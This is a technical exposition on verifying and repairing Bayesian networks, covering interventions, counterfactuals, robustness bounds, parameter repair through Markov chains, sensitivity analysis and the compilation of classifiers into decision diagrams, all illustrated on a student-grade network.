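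P(Intelligence, Difficulty, Test, Letter | do(Grade = A)) = P(Intelligence) × P(Difficulty) × P(Test | Intelligence) × P(Letter | Grade = A)

The last column of the table shows why people confuse conditioning with intervening. The professor looks only at the grade, so an earned A and a free A lead to the same letter. The two operations give different results for the variables that an earned A is evidence about.

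### Writing an intervention as table edits

BayesL has no do-operator, but an analyst can reproduce an intervention by editing probability tables. Grade's table has four rows, one for each combination of intelligence and difficulty. The analyst makes one edit per row, setting the entry for an A to 1, and the rescaling reduces the entries for B and C to 0. Grade then no longer depends on its parents, and every probability in the edited network equals its value under do(Grade = A).

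BayesL cannot edit an entry that is already 1, so the analyst has to skip any row that gives an A with certainty. The number of edits also grows quickly with the number of parents, since a variable with ten two-valued parents has 1,024 rows.

Edits can also describe policies that a do-operator cannot. If the university gave automatic As only in hard courses, the analyst would edit two of the four rows. The single edit to 0.9 can represent a policy, such as extra tutoring for bright students in hard courses, or correct a number that the expert got wrong, and the formula is the same in both cases.

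### Why the arrows have to be causal

The arrows in a Bayesian network need not be causal, so someone could reverse the one between Intelligence and Test and compute the new tables from the old joint distribution. In the new tables, a high Test score has probability 0.275, and high intelligence has probability 0.873 given a high score and 0.083 given a low one. The reversed network has the same joint distribution and the same d-separations as the original, so every BayesL formula without a table edit gets the same answer in both.

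The two networks give different predictions about the effect of coaching. Under do(Test = high), the original network leaves the probability of an A at 0.362, because coaching for the exam does not change intelligence. In the reversed network, the intervention raises the probability of high intelligence to 0.873 and the probability of an A to 0.671. Most people would immediately reject the reversed network because of what they know about exams, but no amount of purely observational data could show which network is right.

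An analyst who reads the result of an intervention as a forecast assumes that the network's arrows represent causal relations, which no check of the joint distribution can confirm. This assumption may be reasonable for an expert-built network. If an algorithm learned the arrows from observational data alone, some of their directions may be arbitrary.

### One student, two answers

Answering the counterfactual question requires a structural model, in which each variable is a function of its parents and of unobserved background factors. Even a network with causal arrows is not enough, since many structural models can produce the same tables. The two below differ only in how luck affects the grade.

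In the first model, each student has a single luck score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which would be the same in any course. In a hard course, a bright student gets a C if the score is below 0.2, a B if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and an A otherwise. In an easy course, the cut-offs are 0.02 and 0.1. Students of low intelligence have their own cut-offs, set in the same way. The second model uses the same cut-offs, but each student has two independent luck scores, one for hard courses and one for easy ones. Both models reproduce Grade's table exactly, and they agree on every conditional probability and every intervention.

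*A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes the standard calculation in three steps: infer the background factors from what happened, make the change, and compute the new outcome. The bright student with a C in a hard course must have had a luck score below 0.2. In the first model, she would have needed at least 0.1 for an A in an easy course, so the probability of an A is 0.5. In the second model, her luck in the hard course is independent of her luck in the easy one, so the probability is 0.9.

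In other structural models with the same tables, the answer can be as high as 1 but not lower than 0.5, because only 10 percent of bright students miss an A in an easy course. Even if all of them were among the 20 percent who get a C in a hard course, the other half of that 20 percent would have got an A in an easy one.

Some counterfactuals are less sensitive to the choice of structural model. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of the effect of a treatment among the people who actually received it. Similarly, in the student network, 90 percent of the students with a C would have received a strong letter if they had got an A. This holds in every structural model as long as the background factors of different variables are independent. The answer can depend on the model when the evidence includes the outcome being asked about, such as the letter a student actually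 received.

BayesL cannot express the question about the bright student because its formulas cannot refer to the same student in two versions of events. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) defines formal languages for all three levels, and these also allow comparisons between probabilities. A checker for the counterfactual language would need a structural model as input. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) assumes such a model and works backward through the graph to find changes that would have altered an outcome. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) uses structural models to generate exercises for language models, and accepts any answer that is possible under some background state compatible with the observations. With the single luck score, it would count A, B and C all as correct for our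 student. This check rules out impossible answers but does not distinguish likely from unlikely ones.

### The worst case over many interventions

An analyst who trusts the causal arrows but knows nothing about luck scores can still verify much about interventions. A table edit tests one change at a time, but Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, look for the worst result that any change to certain tables could produce. Their motivating example is an insurer offering lower premiums to drivers who have taken a driving class. Once the discount exists, risk-seeking drivers have a reason to take the class too, and a rule that fitted the old data may stop working.

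The method takes a causal Bayesian network, a decision function, a bad event and a list of variables whose tables might change. The decision function becomes an extra node whose parents are the features it uses, so "the decision function predicts low cost and the actual cost is high" is an ordinary event in the enlarged network. The interventional robustness problem is to find the highest probability the bad event can reach when someone replaces the listed tables with any others and leaves the remaining tables fixed.

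Wang and colleagues use "intervention" to cover more than the do-operator. Their parametric interventions replace a variable's table but keep its parents. Their structural interventions may also give it new parents, if the graph stays free of cycles.

The student network shows why the wider class matters. Suppose a recruiter treats a high Test score as proof of high intelligence and a low score as proof of low intelligence. The recruiter is wrong about 9.5 percent of students. If everyone scores high, the recruiter is wrong about 70 percent of them, and if everyone scores low, about 30 percent. But a new table for Test could give high scores to the less intelligent students and low scores to the more intelligent ones, which would make the recruiter wrong about every student. No do-intervention on Test can produce that result, because a do-intervention gives all students the same score.

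In a small example from Wang and colleagues, an insurer wants the probability that a driver gets a low premium and then has an accident to stay below 0.1. Drivers qualify for the low premium if they have taken a class and are either young with a budget car or older with a luxury car. The true worst case is 0.126, which occurs when each age group buys the car that qualifies. Two simpler methods wrongly put the worst case under the limit. A search over do-interventions finds 0.0635, because it has to give everyone the same type of car, and adding up the effects of changing one table at a time gives 0.086.

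The worst case can always be reached with tables containing only zeros and ones, because the probability of the event is linear in each row. The number of candidates is therefore finite, but it can be enormous. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem and MAP can each be translated into the other with a limited increase in treewidth, so it is about as hard as MAP. They therefore compute upper and lower bounds instead of the exact answer.

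### How the bounds work

A single logical formula encodes the network and the decision function, and a compiler turns this formula into an arithmetic circuit. The circuit consists of additions and multiplications, and its inputs are the table entries and the evidence. At each addition, the branches stand for different values of one variable. A single pass through the circuit computes the probability of an event in time proportional to the circuit's size.

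For the upper bound, the algorithm changes this pass by setting all table entries of the changeable variables to 1 and taking the maximum of the branches instead of their sum wherever the circuit branches on a changeable variable.

In the recruiter example, the circuit branches on Intelligence and then on Test. For low intelligence, only the high-score branch leads to an error, so the maximum is 1. For high intelligence, only the low-score branch does, so the maximum is again 1. The weighted sum of these maxima, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, is 1, which is the correct worst case.

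If the circuit branched on Test first, the algorithm would have to choose one score for everybody and would return 0.7, which is below the true worst case and therefore not an upper bound. Wang and colleagues therefore force the compiler to put the parents of each changeable variable before the variable itself.

Branching on more variables than necessary before Test does less harm. If the circuit also branched on Grade before Test, the algorithm could choose a different score for each grade, although a real table for Test can depend only on Intelligence. The bound might then be higher than necessary, but it would still be valid. This also helps explain how the same pass can cover structural interventions, since a variable's new parents only have to come before it in the circuit.

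The lower bound comes from a search that starts with some set of tables, changes one row at a time to whatever makes the bad event most likely, and stops when no single-row change makes it more likely. The resulting tables are a concrete example of how badly the rule can do. Changing several rows at once might make the event even more likely, so the search gives only a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, the worst case is known exactly.

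Not every circuit allows this kind of calculation. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) considers circuits that represent only the observed distribution, perhaps learned from data. For these circuits, even a standard formula for the effect of one intervention, which averages over a suitable set of other variables, is #P-hard to compute. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) identifies extra conditions on the circuit under which the formula takes linear time. A circuit that Wang and colleagues compile from a causal network avoids this problem because the network's tables remain inputs to the circuit, and an intervention changes those inputs.

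### An insurer's classifier

Their case study uses the 27-variable insurance network that also appears in the BayesL benchmark. An insurer predicts whether a customer's medical costs will exceed a thousand, using age, driving history and car model. In the original network, 7.2 percent of customers have high costs, and the classifier misses them in 2.5 percent of all cases. Customers might hide past accidents, choose another car, or change the cushioning that protects people inside it. Wang and colleagues allow structural interventions on these variables and obtain the following upper bounds:

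| What customers can change | High cost, predicted low | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Car model | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| Driving history and car model | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Driving history and cushioning | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Car model and cushioning | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Whenever customers can change their driving history, the two columns are equal, so the classifier could miss every expensive customer. Wang and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the classifier, which always predicts low costs if the driving history is "none", regardless of the customer's age and car.

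The classifier, by contrast, does not use cushioning, so changing it cannot affect the classifier's predictions. Worse cushioning leads to more serious injuries, and the classifier misses some of the additional high costs.

The table does not show how likely these changes are. A customer has an obvious reason to hide an accident, but hardly any reason to remove the cushioning from a car. The algorithm assumes that an opponent who wants the insurer to lose money could make either change. A small bound is therefore reassuring, while a large one is a reason to check the tables that produce it. The bounds also assume that the tables held fixed in the analysis stay the same in practice. If customers who buy a different car also start to drive differently, the true rate could exceed the bound.

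### How close the bounds are

Wang and colleagues compared the two bounds on five networks. These are some of their results for false negatives:

| Network | Changeable variables | Before any change | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 2 | 0.0245 | 0.1181 | 0.1276 |
| Insurance | 6 | 0.0245 | 0.3275 | 0.3433 |
| Windows 95 printing | 2 | 0.2106 | 0.2111 | 0.2111 |
| Liver disease (hepar2) | 7 | 0.0367 | 0.1029 | 0.1029 |
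| Physics tutoring (andes) | 4 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0025 |

The insurance result for six variables covers about 10³⁶ different interventions. That is too many to check one by one with BayesL edits, but the algorithm covers them all in a single pass, and each run took at most a few seconds. For three other insurance variables, including anti-theft devices, both bounds equal the original rate, which proves that no change to those tables can raise it.

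The gaps are mostly small, as Wang and colleagues say, but in the tutoring network the upper bound is almost twice the lower bound. The result therefore does not show whether the four variables matter at all.

Compiling the circuit takes longer than computing the bounds. For the insurance network, the required order makes the circuit about five times larger, and compilation takes four seconds. For the printing network, the circuit grows from 1.2 million to 52 million connections, and compilation takes 77 seconds. Compiling the tutoring network with the full order was too demanding, and even a partial order took 13 minutes. An analyst can reuse a circuit compiled with a full order for any choice of changeable variables, as long as those variables keep the same parents.

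### Checking causal formulas and causal models

More recent work verifies other parts of a causal analysis, such as the formulas researchers use to calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data. In *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions*, Freni, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) study how to decide whether a proposed formula is correct for a given causal graph.

The probability of a high Test score under do(Grade = A) is 0.275. One correct formula takes the probability of a high score given an A and each level of intelligence, and averages over how common those levels are among all students. Averaging over easy and hard courses instead looks just as sensible, but it gives 0.546. This is wrong because, among students with an A, those in hard courses are more likely to be bright.

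Existing algorithms can produce a correct formula if there is one, but they do not settle whether a different formula is also correct. Searching for a proof may not settle it either, because the search may run forever if no proof exists. Freni and colleagues instead generate random models that fit the graph and compare the formula's result with the true effect in each. One disagreement refutes the formula, as happened with the student tables. Agreement is weaker evidence in general, but they prove that the test gives the right answer with probability 1 for a broad class of parametric models.

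This still takes the graph as given. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) starts with several candidate models that fit the same observations. Its procedure finds an intervention on which the candidates disagree, carries it out on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It stops when no intervention below a chosen cost can separate the remaining ones. Coaching a random group of students for the exam would be enough to separate the two student networks with opposite arrows, since one predicts that 36 percent of the group would get an A and the other predicts 67 percent.

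The resulting certificate holds only if the true model was among the candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on classifiers trained to read handwritten digits in images where ink colour was correlated with digit size. The classifiers made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when someone edited a single digit, their answers did not match the digit's shape 26 percent of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what a classifier was responding to. But some classifiers bypassed an internal unit that every candidate model relied on. Certificates about that unit could be wrong without any warning, and twenty further random interventions exposed 69 percent of the wrong ones.

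## Repairing a network until it meets a constraint

When a specification fails, the analyst may want to know which change to the tables would make it true. With BayesL, the analyst has to find this change by trial and error, because each formula tests an edit with one particular number. Other programs have searched for such changes automatically since at least 2002, though only within narrow limits. Salmani and Katoen laid the groundwork for a more general search by translating Bayesian networks with fixed tables into Markov chains. In later work, they left some table entries unknown and had an algorithm find values for them.

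### From the student network to a Markov chain

A Markov chain consists of states and transitions between them, where the probability of each transition depends only on the current state. The central question about a chain is reachability, the probability of ever entering one of a given set of states from the initial state. A model checker computes this probability by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state.

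Translating the student network starts with listing its variables so that parents come before their children, for example Intelligence, Difficulty, Grade, Test, Letter. No variable has a value in the initial state. The first transition sets Intelligence to low or high, with the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 from its table. The second sets Difficulty, and the third sets Grade, using the row of its table that matches the values of Intelligence and Difficulty. Once Test and Letter are also set, every variable has a value and the chain stays in that state.

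The result is a tree with 1 + 2 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 48 = 91 states. Its 48 leaves are the complete assignments. Multiplying the probabilities along the path to a leaf gives the joint probability of that assignment.

A conditional query becomes a ratio of two reachability probabilities. For the probability of high intelligence given a C, the numerator is the probability that the chain reaches "high, easy, C" (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0036) or "high, hard, C" (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024), for a total of 0.0276. The denominator is the probability that it reaches any state with a C, 0.3496. The ratio is about 0.079.

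Such trees quickly become very large. The tree for the 76-variable printing network has about 10¹⁹ states, and Salmani and Katoen could handle it only by storing it as a decision diagram, which keeps one copy of identical subtrees. *Automatically Finding the Right Probabilities in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2023) uses a smaller chain that drops a value once no later variable depends on it. This chain has 9,947 states for the printing network and 16 for the student network if Test comes directly after Intelligence.

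They also offer a translation tailored to the evidence, in which the chain returns to its initial state whenever a path contradicts the evidence. For the query about a C, this happens after every A or B, which has probability 0.6504. If x is the probability of eventually arriving at a bright student with a C, then x = 0.0276 + 0.6504x, so x is again 0.079. Restarting has the same effect as dividing by the probability of the evidence. BayesL's rejection sampling works on the same principle, but the chain gives the exact answer.

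### Comparison with weighted model counting

Many exact inference programs rely on weighted model counting. They encode the network as a logical formula, give every satisfying assignment a weight and add up the weights. One of the best is Ace, which compiles the formula into an arithmetic circuit, as Wang and colleagues do. Salmani and Katoen compared Ace on networks from the bnlearn repository with their own tool, which uses the model checker Storm. Both programs had to compute the probability of every value of every variable, and the reported times exclude translation and compilation.

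On most networks, Storm took about as long as Ace or slightly less. On the 135-variable Pathfinder network, Ace stopped with an error, while Storm needed 0.014 seconds. Ace was faster on the mildew, barley and physics tutoring networks, whose tables repeat the same numbers many times. The tutoring network, for example, has 1,157 table entries but only 19 distinct values. Ace stores equal entries once, while the translation into a chain does not take advantage of the repetition.

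Storm did better on conditions that join many variables with "or". Its running time hardly changed as the number of variables rose from one to 16. Ace needs an extra node for such a condition, much like the nodes that BayesL adds, and this node's table grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Leaving out compilation flatters any method that is slow to compile. A second comparison includes it. The competitor here is a probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), another compiled form of a network, and Storm first merges states that behave identically:

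| Network | Method | Construction | All probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 printing | Storm | 0.149 s | 0.002 s |
| Windows 95 printing | PSDD | 0.047 s | 0.017 s |
| Physics tutoring | Storm | 154.7 s | 0.58 s |
| Physics tutoring | PSDD | 4.7 s | 3.42 s |

An analyst would have to repeat the computation on the tutoring network more than fifty times before Storm's faster answers made up for its slower construction. Switching to Markov chains has little benefit for ordinary queries, but it is more useful when some of the network's probabilities are unknown.

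### One unknown entry

Let q be the probability that a bright student in a hard course gets an A. The textbook value is 0.5. The other two grades share the remainder in the ratio 3 to 2, as they do after a table edit in BayesL. These students make up 12 percent of the total, and they get a strong letter with probability 0.364 + 0.536q. For all students together, this gives

P(Letter = strong) = 0.502 + 0.064 × (q − 0.5)

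If at least 52 percent of students must get a strong letter, q has to be at least 0.775. No value of q can meet a 55 percent constraint, because even q = 1 gives only 53.4 percent.

The formula is a straight line because the product for each complete assignment contains only one entry from Grade's table. A conditional probability is a ratio of two such lines:

P(Intelligence = high | Letter = strong) = (0.198 + 0.064q) / (0.470 + 0.064q)

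This ratio, called a sensitivity function, either rises or falls over the whole range of q, so its extreme values are at q = 0 and q = 1. *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) uses this shortcut to find how far a change to one table entry can move a clinical conclusion. In the student network, the probability of high intelligence given a strong letter stays between 0.421 and 0.491, so no change to q can make a student with a strong letter more likely than not to be highly intelligent.

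When several tables have unknown entries, the answer contains products of those unknowns. If one unknown appears in more than one table, the answer can also contain powers of it, for example when a patient takes the same test of unknown reliability twice. The answer is still a rational function, meaning one polynomial divided by another. In the Markov chain, the unknowns are labels on transitions. The model checker removes the intermediate states one at a time and multiplies the labels on either side, until only the function remains.

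### Hundreds of unknown entries

Earlier methods usually allowed one or two unknowns, or confined them to a single table. Salmani and Katoen (2021), in *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks*, removed these restrictions and reported results for several hundred unknowns. In the longer 2023 article, Salmani and Katoen computed the sensitivity function of a weather-forecasting network with 380 unknowns in 33 seconds and that of the printing network with 200 unknowns in 437 seconds. (The article's running text gives these times in minutes, but its table and conclusion support seconds.)

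The printing network's function has 7.5 million terms, so an analyst won't learn anything by reading it, though a program can evaluate it. The weather network's function has only 9,943 terms because its unknowns are all in three tables.

An analyst can find values that satisfy a constraint without writing out the function. One method starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the unknowns in the direction that most improves the probability, while the model checker tests each candidate. Another replaces the problem with a series of simpler optimisation problems. On the weather network with 853 unknowns, the first took 186 seconds and the second 84. Neither method is designed to keep the values close to those in the original tables. The experiments also favoured the first method, because Salmani and Katoen had used it to find the lowest probability it could reach and then set the threshold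 10 percent above that, so a solution always existed. In practice, an analyst does not know whether a solution exists, and an unsuccessful search does not prove that there is none.

Parameter lifting can prove that no value in a range meets a constraint. It examines a whole box of values at once, such as all q between 0 and 1. At each state, it sets every unknown to the end of its range that makes the target more likely, which gives an upper bound for the whole box. Choosing the ends that make the target less likely gives a lower bound. For the 55 percent constraint on strong letters, the upper bound is 0.534, so the algorithm rejects the entire range of q in one step. If the threshold lies between the bounds, it splits the box and checks each part. The bounds are always valid, but they can be wider than necessary because an unknown that occurs at several states may take a different value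 at each.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of unknowns. On the printing network with eight unknowns, the algorithm decided 64 percent of the possible combinations in 71 seconds, but needed 781 seconds to reach 65 percent.

### The smallest change

Analysts rarely want a repair that rewrites half of the tables. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche 2011, first published in 2002) describes SamIam, a tool that finds the smallest change to each entry, taken separately, that is enough to meet the constraint. Because each probability is a linear function of the entry, the tool can solve for all entries in about the time one ordinary query takes.

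One example is a fire alarm network. People are reported to be leaving a building, but there is no smoke. The network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone tampered with the alarm, and the user wants at least 0.65. SamIam finds that the user could either lower the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 or raise the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036. No single change to the tables for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving would be enough. The example also shows that small errors in the tables can matter, contrary to common belief, since a change of 0.016 in one entry moves the answer by 0.15.

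Chan and Darwiche measure changes by odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). If a repair multiplies the odds of one entry by some factor, it cannot change the odds of any query by more than that factor. They use the logarithm of the factor as the distance between the old and new networks, so the repair with the smallest distance puts the tightest limit on how much any other query can change.

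*Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche 2012, first published in 2004) extends the method to all entries of one table and, with more computation, to several tables. This can meet constraints that changing a single entry cannot. In the fire alarm network with evidence of smoke and people leaving, no single change to the alarm's table can bring the probability of tampering from 2.87 percent down to 1 percent, but changing several entries together can. An analyst who had tried only single entries might have concluded that the table was irrelevant.

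*Finding an ε-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2023) combines the search for a small change with parameter lifting. The algorithm draws a small box around the original parameter values and enlarges it until some part of it satisfies the constraint, then picks the closest solution found. In the paper's example, a person tests positive for COVID-19 on both an antigen test and a PCR test. The network gives a probability of 0.0111 that this person is not infected, and the constraint allows at most 0.009. The two adjustable parameters are the probability that the antigen test detects an infection with symptoms, originally 0.72, and the probability that the PCR test detects an infection, originally 0.95. The algorithm raises them to 0.921 and 0.975.

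The values 0.89 and 0.999 also satisfy the constraint, with a slightly smaller change. Their straight-line distance from the original pair is 0.177, compared with 0.202 for the published solution. (The paper prints 0.041, which is the square of 0.202.) The algorithm stops when it has decided 99 percent of the box by volume, and the closer solution probably lies in the remaining 1 percent. Deciding more of the box takes much longer. With four unknowns in the printing network, going from 90 to 95 percent increased the running time from 31 seconds to 19 minutes and reduced the distance only from 0.424 to 0.410.

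The practical limit is about eight unknowns. Proving that no repair exists is much faster, because the algorithm can often reject the whole space of possible repairs in one step. For a network of medical alarms with eight unknowns, the proof took under two seconds.

### Is the repaired number any truer?

A repair guarantees that the network meets the constraint, but it provides no evidence that the new number is correct. Sometimes this does not matter. In another example from Chan and Darwiche, a pregnancy test has to confirm pregnancy with a probability of 95 percent instead of 90. SamIam computes a repair that lowers the blood test's false-positive rate from 10 to 5.8 percent and its false-negative rate from 30 to 19.1 percent. A clinic can make the new numbers correct by buying a blood test with these error rates.

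The objection is serious when the tables are supposed to describe the world as it is. In the student network, an analyst may expect that a strong letter makes high intelligence at least as likely as low. The actual probability is 0.458. These are all the single-entry changes that would raise it to 0.5:

| Entry | Now | Needed | Odds change by a factor of | Share of strong letters afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
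| High intelligence | 0.30 | 0.336 | 1.18 | 0.516 |
| C for low intelligence, easy course | 0.30 | 0.438 | 1.82 | 0.461 |
| Strong letter for a B | 0.60 | 0.378 | 2.47 | 0.438 |
| A for low intelligence, easy course | 0.30 | 0.120 | 3.13 | 0.461 |
| Easy course | 0.60 | 0.322 | 3.16 | 0.423 |
| C for low intelligence, hard course | 0.70 | 0.933 | 5.94 | 0.461 |

The constraint provides no basis for choosing between the repairs in this table. The repairs also have different side effects, as the last column shows, so an analyst who adopts one must recheck all other specifications.

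The smallest change does not reliably show where the error is. Here it raises the share of bright students, and it would do so whatever the error was. Intelligence has no parents, so multiplying its prior odds by 1.18 multiplies its odds given a strong letter by the same factor. The guarantee about odds means that no repair could achieve this with a smaller factor. The same argument applies to every question about a two-valued variable without parents. If the analyst forgot that most students are not bright, the repair would change the network to fit that mistake.

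A list of possible repairs is still useful as a list of things to check. Each row corresponds to a factual question that someone may be able to answer from records, such as whether the professor really writes strong letters for 60 percent of students with a B. The list also shows that no error in the Test table, or in one entry for the grades of bright students, can explain the surprising answer by itself. If the list is empty, then several entries are wrong, the graph is wrong or the expectation is wrong. Chan and Darwiche explicitly assume that the graph is correct when experts use their tool to adjust a network, so the tool helps to investigate only the first and third possibilities.

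How much attention an entry deserves also depends on how well people know its value. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) treats table entries as uncertain and calculates how much the uncertainty of a result would fall if one entry's variance were cut to a tenth. It does this for each of the 43 parameters of a network about algal activity. In the student network, the share of strong letters responds about six times as strongly to the share of bright students as to q. If both were equally uncertain, the share of bright students would contribute about 35 times as much variance, so it would be the better one to measure.

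None of this requires a Markov chain. *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson, 2021) presents bnmonitor as a way to validate a network before anyone uses it for risk assessment, and illustrates it on medical data. Validation seems a better use of sensitivity analysis than automatic repair, at least for networks that describe facts.

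### What an analyst can read off the chain

Salmani and Katoen's tool automatically turns queries into formulas about the chain, but anyone who wants to check a formula has to understand the translation. In the leaner chain, earlier values may be gone by the time a path ends, so the formula has to rule out violations along the way. The probability of high intelligence given a C becomes a fraction. Its numerator is one minus the probability of ever entering a state with low intelligence, an A or a B, and its denominator is one minus the probability of ever entering a state with an A or a B. BayesL, whose designers prefer specifications about the network itself, expresses the same query as P(Intelligence = high | Grade = C).

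The chain also puts the variables in an order that the network does not specify. The translator chooses whether Test comes before or after Difficulty, but a reader could easily mistake this choice for the order of events. Independence is also harder to see in the chain. In the 91-state tree, the probability of a strong letter after an A appears on eight separate transitions, and a reader would have to notice that all eight labels are equal to conclude that the professor looks only at the grade.

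When a probability exceeds its limit, a model checker for Markov chains can supply a counterexample, a part of the chain that breaks the limit by itself. Suppose that at most 30 percent of students should get a strong letter. If we leave Test aside, three paths are enough to refute this: bright students with an A in an easy course (14.6 percent of all students), other students with an A in an easy course (11.3 percent) and other students with a B in an easy course (10.1 percent), all with strong letters. The analyst learns much more from this than from BayesL's "false". Counterexamples work less well when the limit is close to the true value. For a limit of 50 percent, the smallest one consists of nine of the twelve paths that lead to a strong letter.

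## Classifiers compiled into decision diagrams

Many people who use a Bayesian network need only a decision, such as whether to admit an applicant, so they never look at a probability. A Bayesian network classifier makes this decision by computing the probability of a class variable from observed features and comparing it with a threshold. The resulting yes-or-no rule is the classifier's decision function. In 2018 and 2019, Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche turned such rules into diagrams that an algorithm can analyse without computing any more probabilities.

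The student network can act as a classifier. Let the class be high intelligence, the features Test and Letter, and the threshold one half:

| Test | Letter | Probability of high intelligence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | strong | 0.931 | yes |
| high | weak | 0.723 | yes |
| low | strong | 0.151 | no |
| low | weak | 0.033 | no |

The classifier decides yes exactly when the Test score is high. When the score is low, high intelligence is more than four times as probable with a strong letter as with a weak one, but the decision is no with either letter. The recruiter who looked only at the Test score therefore used the same rule as this classifier.

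### From a table to a diagram

Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, uses a small classifier with four features, A, G, F and M, each of which is on or off. The threshold is again one half. These are the probabilities of a yes for all 16 combinations, calculated from the network's tables:

| F | G | M | A off | A on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 0.569 | 0.673 |
| on | off | on | 0.525 | 0.632 |
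| on | on | off | 0.524 | 0.632 |
| on | off | off | 0.472 | 0.581 |
| off | on | on | 0.376 | 0.483 |
| off | off | on | 0.317 | 0.419 |
| off | on | off | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| off | off | off | 0.250 | 0.341 |

Seven of the 16 combinations get a yes, namely those with F on and at least one of A, G and M on. This simple rule would be hard to guess from the network, which has two hidden variables between the class and most of the features.

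An ordered decision diagram represents such a rule as a flowchart. Each node tests one feature, each path tests the features in the same order, and each path ends in yes or no. With the order A, G, F, M, the diagram for this classifier works as follows:

- If A is on, F alone decides.
- If A is off and G is on, F alone decides again, and the path leads to the same F node as before.
- If A and G are both off, the path leads to a second F node. If F is off there, the decision is no. If F is on, M decides.

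This takes five nodes, while a full tree would need 15. The diagram is smaller because two paths can lead to the same node whenever the rest of the decision is the same for both.

A diagram also makes questions about all inputs quick to answer. BayesL can express "whatever the Test result" only by listing the cases. In a diagram, an algorithm can fix some features, follow every remaining path and check whether they all end in the same decision. Because paths share nodes, the time this takes grows with the number of nodes rather than the number of combinations.

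### Compiling without listing every case

The compiler has to detect that two parts of the diagram will be identical before it expands them. Expanding the features one by one into a full tree and merging identical parts afterwards is impractical, because a tree for 38 features has about 275 billion leaves.

This is easiest in a naive Bayes classifier, where every feature has the class as its only parent. The odds of a yes are then the prior odds multiplied by one factor per feature. Once the compiler has fixed the first few features, they affect the sub-classifier over the remaining features only through the odds so far. Two sub-classifiers that start from different odds have the same decision function, and can share a node, if they give the same answer for every combination of the remaining features.

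The same reasoning limits the size of the diagram. Suppose there are n features with b values each, and the compiler has fixed k of them. There are bᵏ ways to do this, so there are at most bᵏ sub-classifiers at this level. There are also at most bⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 distinct sub-classifiers, because the remaining features can be combined in bⁿ⁻ᵏ ways, and the odds so far only determine where the cut-off falls in the ranking of these combinations. The two limits are about equal when k = n/2, so the diagram has at most on the order of b^(n/2) nodes. For 20 two-valued features, that is a few thousand nodes, compared with about a million combinations of feature values.

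*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* extends compilation to latent trees, in which hidden variables may lie between the class and the features. The bound for latent trees is on the order of b^(3n/4). Compiling even a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast for every such classifier.

For networks of arbitrary structure, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2019), in *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs*, look for a hidden variable that d-separates some of the features from the class and all other features. In the four-feature classifier, one such variable, called N1, separates F and M from A, G and the class. Anything F and M reveal about the class passes through N1. After fixing A and G, the compiler only has to know how strongly F and M must favour N1 being on, as a likelihood ratio, for the decision to be yes:

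| A | G | Ratio needed for a yes |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.65 |
| on | off | 0.97 |
| off | on | 1.39 |
| off | off | 2.08 |

F and M can produce only four ratios: 2.54 if both are on, 1.69 if only F is on, 0.58 if only M is on and 0.34 if neither is. The first three requirements in the table lie between 0.58 and 1.69, so in those cases the decision is yes exactly when F is on, and one compiled node serves all three. Only the last case needs a second node. The range from 0.58 to 1.69 is the equivalence interval. The compiler stores an interval with every finished sub-classifier and looks up each new sub-classifier before expanding it.

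The features between one separating variable and the next form a block, and within a block the compiler has to try every combination. The largest block therefore has a strong effect on the running time, as these results from Shih show:

| Network | Features | Largest block | Nodes in the diagram | Compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 printing | 16 | 13 | 890 | 5 s |
| emdec6g | 27 | 10 | 122 | 11 s |
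| emdec6g | 30 | 21 | 4,154 | 41 min |
| Physics tutoring (andes) | 24 | 19 | 2,107 | 7.6 h |
| tcc4e | 38 | 26 | 22,508 | 25 h |

Three extra features in emdec6g made compilation more than 200 times slower because the largest block grew from 10 features to 21. The tutoring network has fewer features but takes much longer to compile, since every probability computation in it takes a long time. But an analyst has to compile a classifier only once, and the diagrams are small compared with the number of combinations they cover.

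### Two ways to explain a yes

Once the diagram exists, an algorithm can use it to explain individual decisions. Shih, Choi and Darwiche define two kinds of explanation.

A minimum-cardinality explanation of a yes decision shows which "on" features are enough to produce it. The algorithm switches off as many features as it can without changing the decision and reports the ones still on. For a no decision, it switches on as many features as it can and reports the ones still off.

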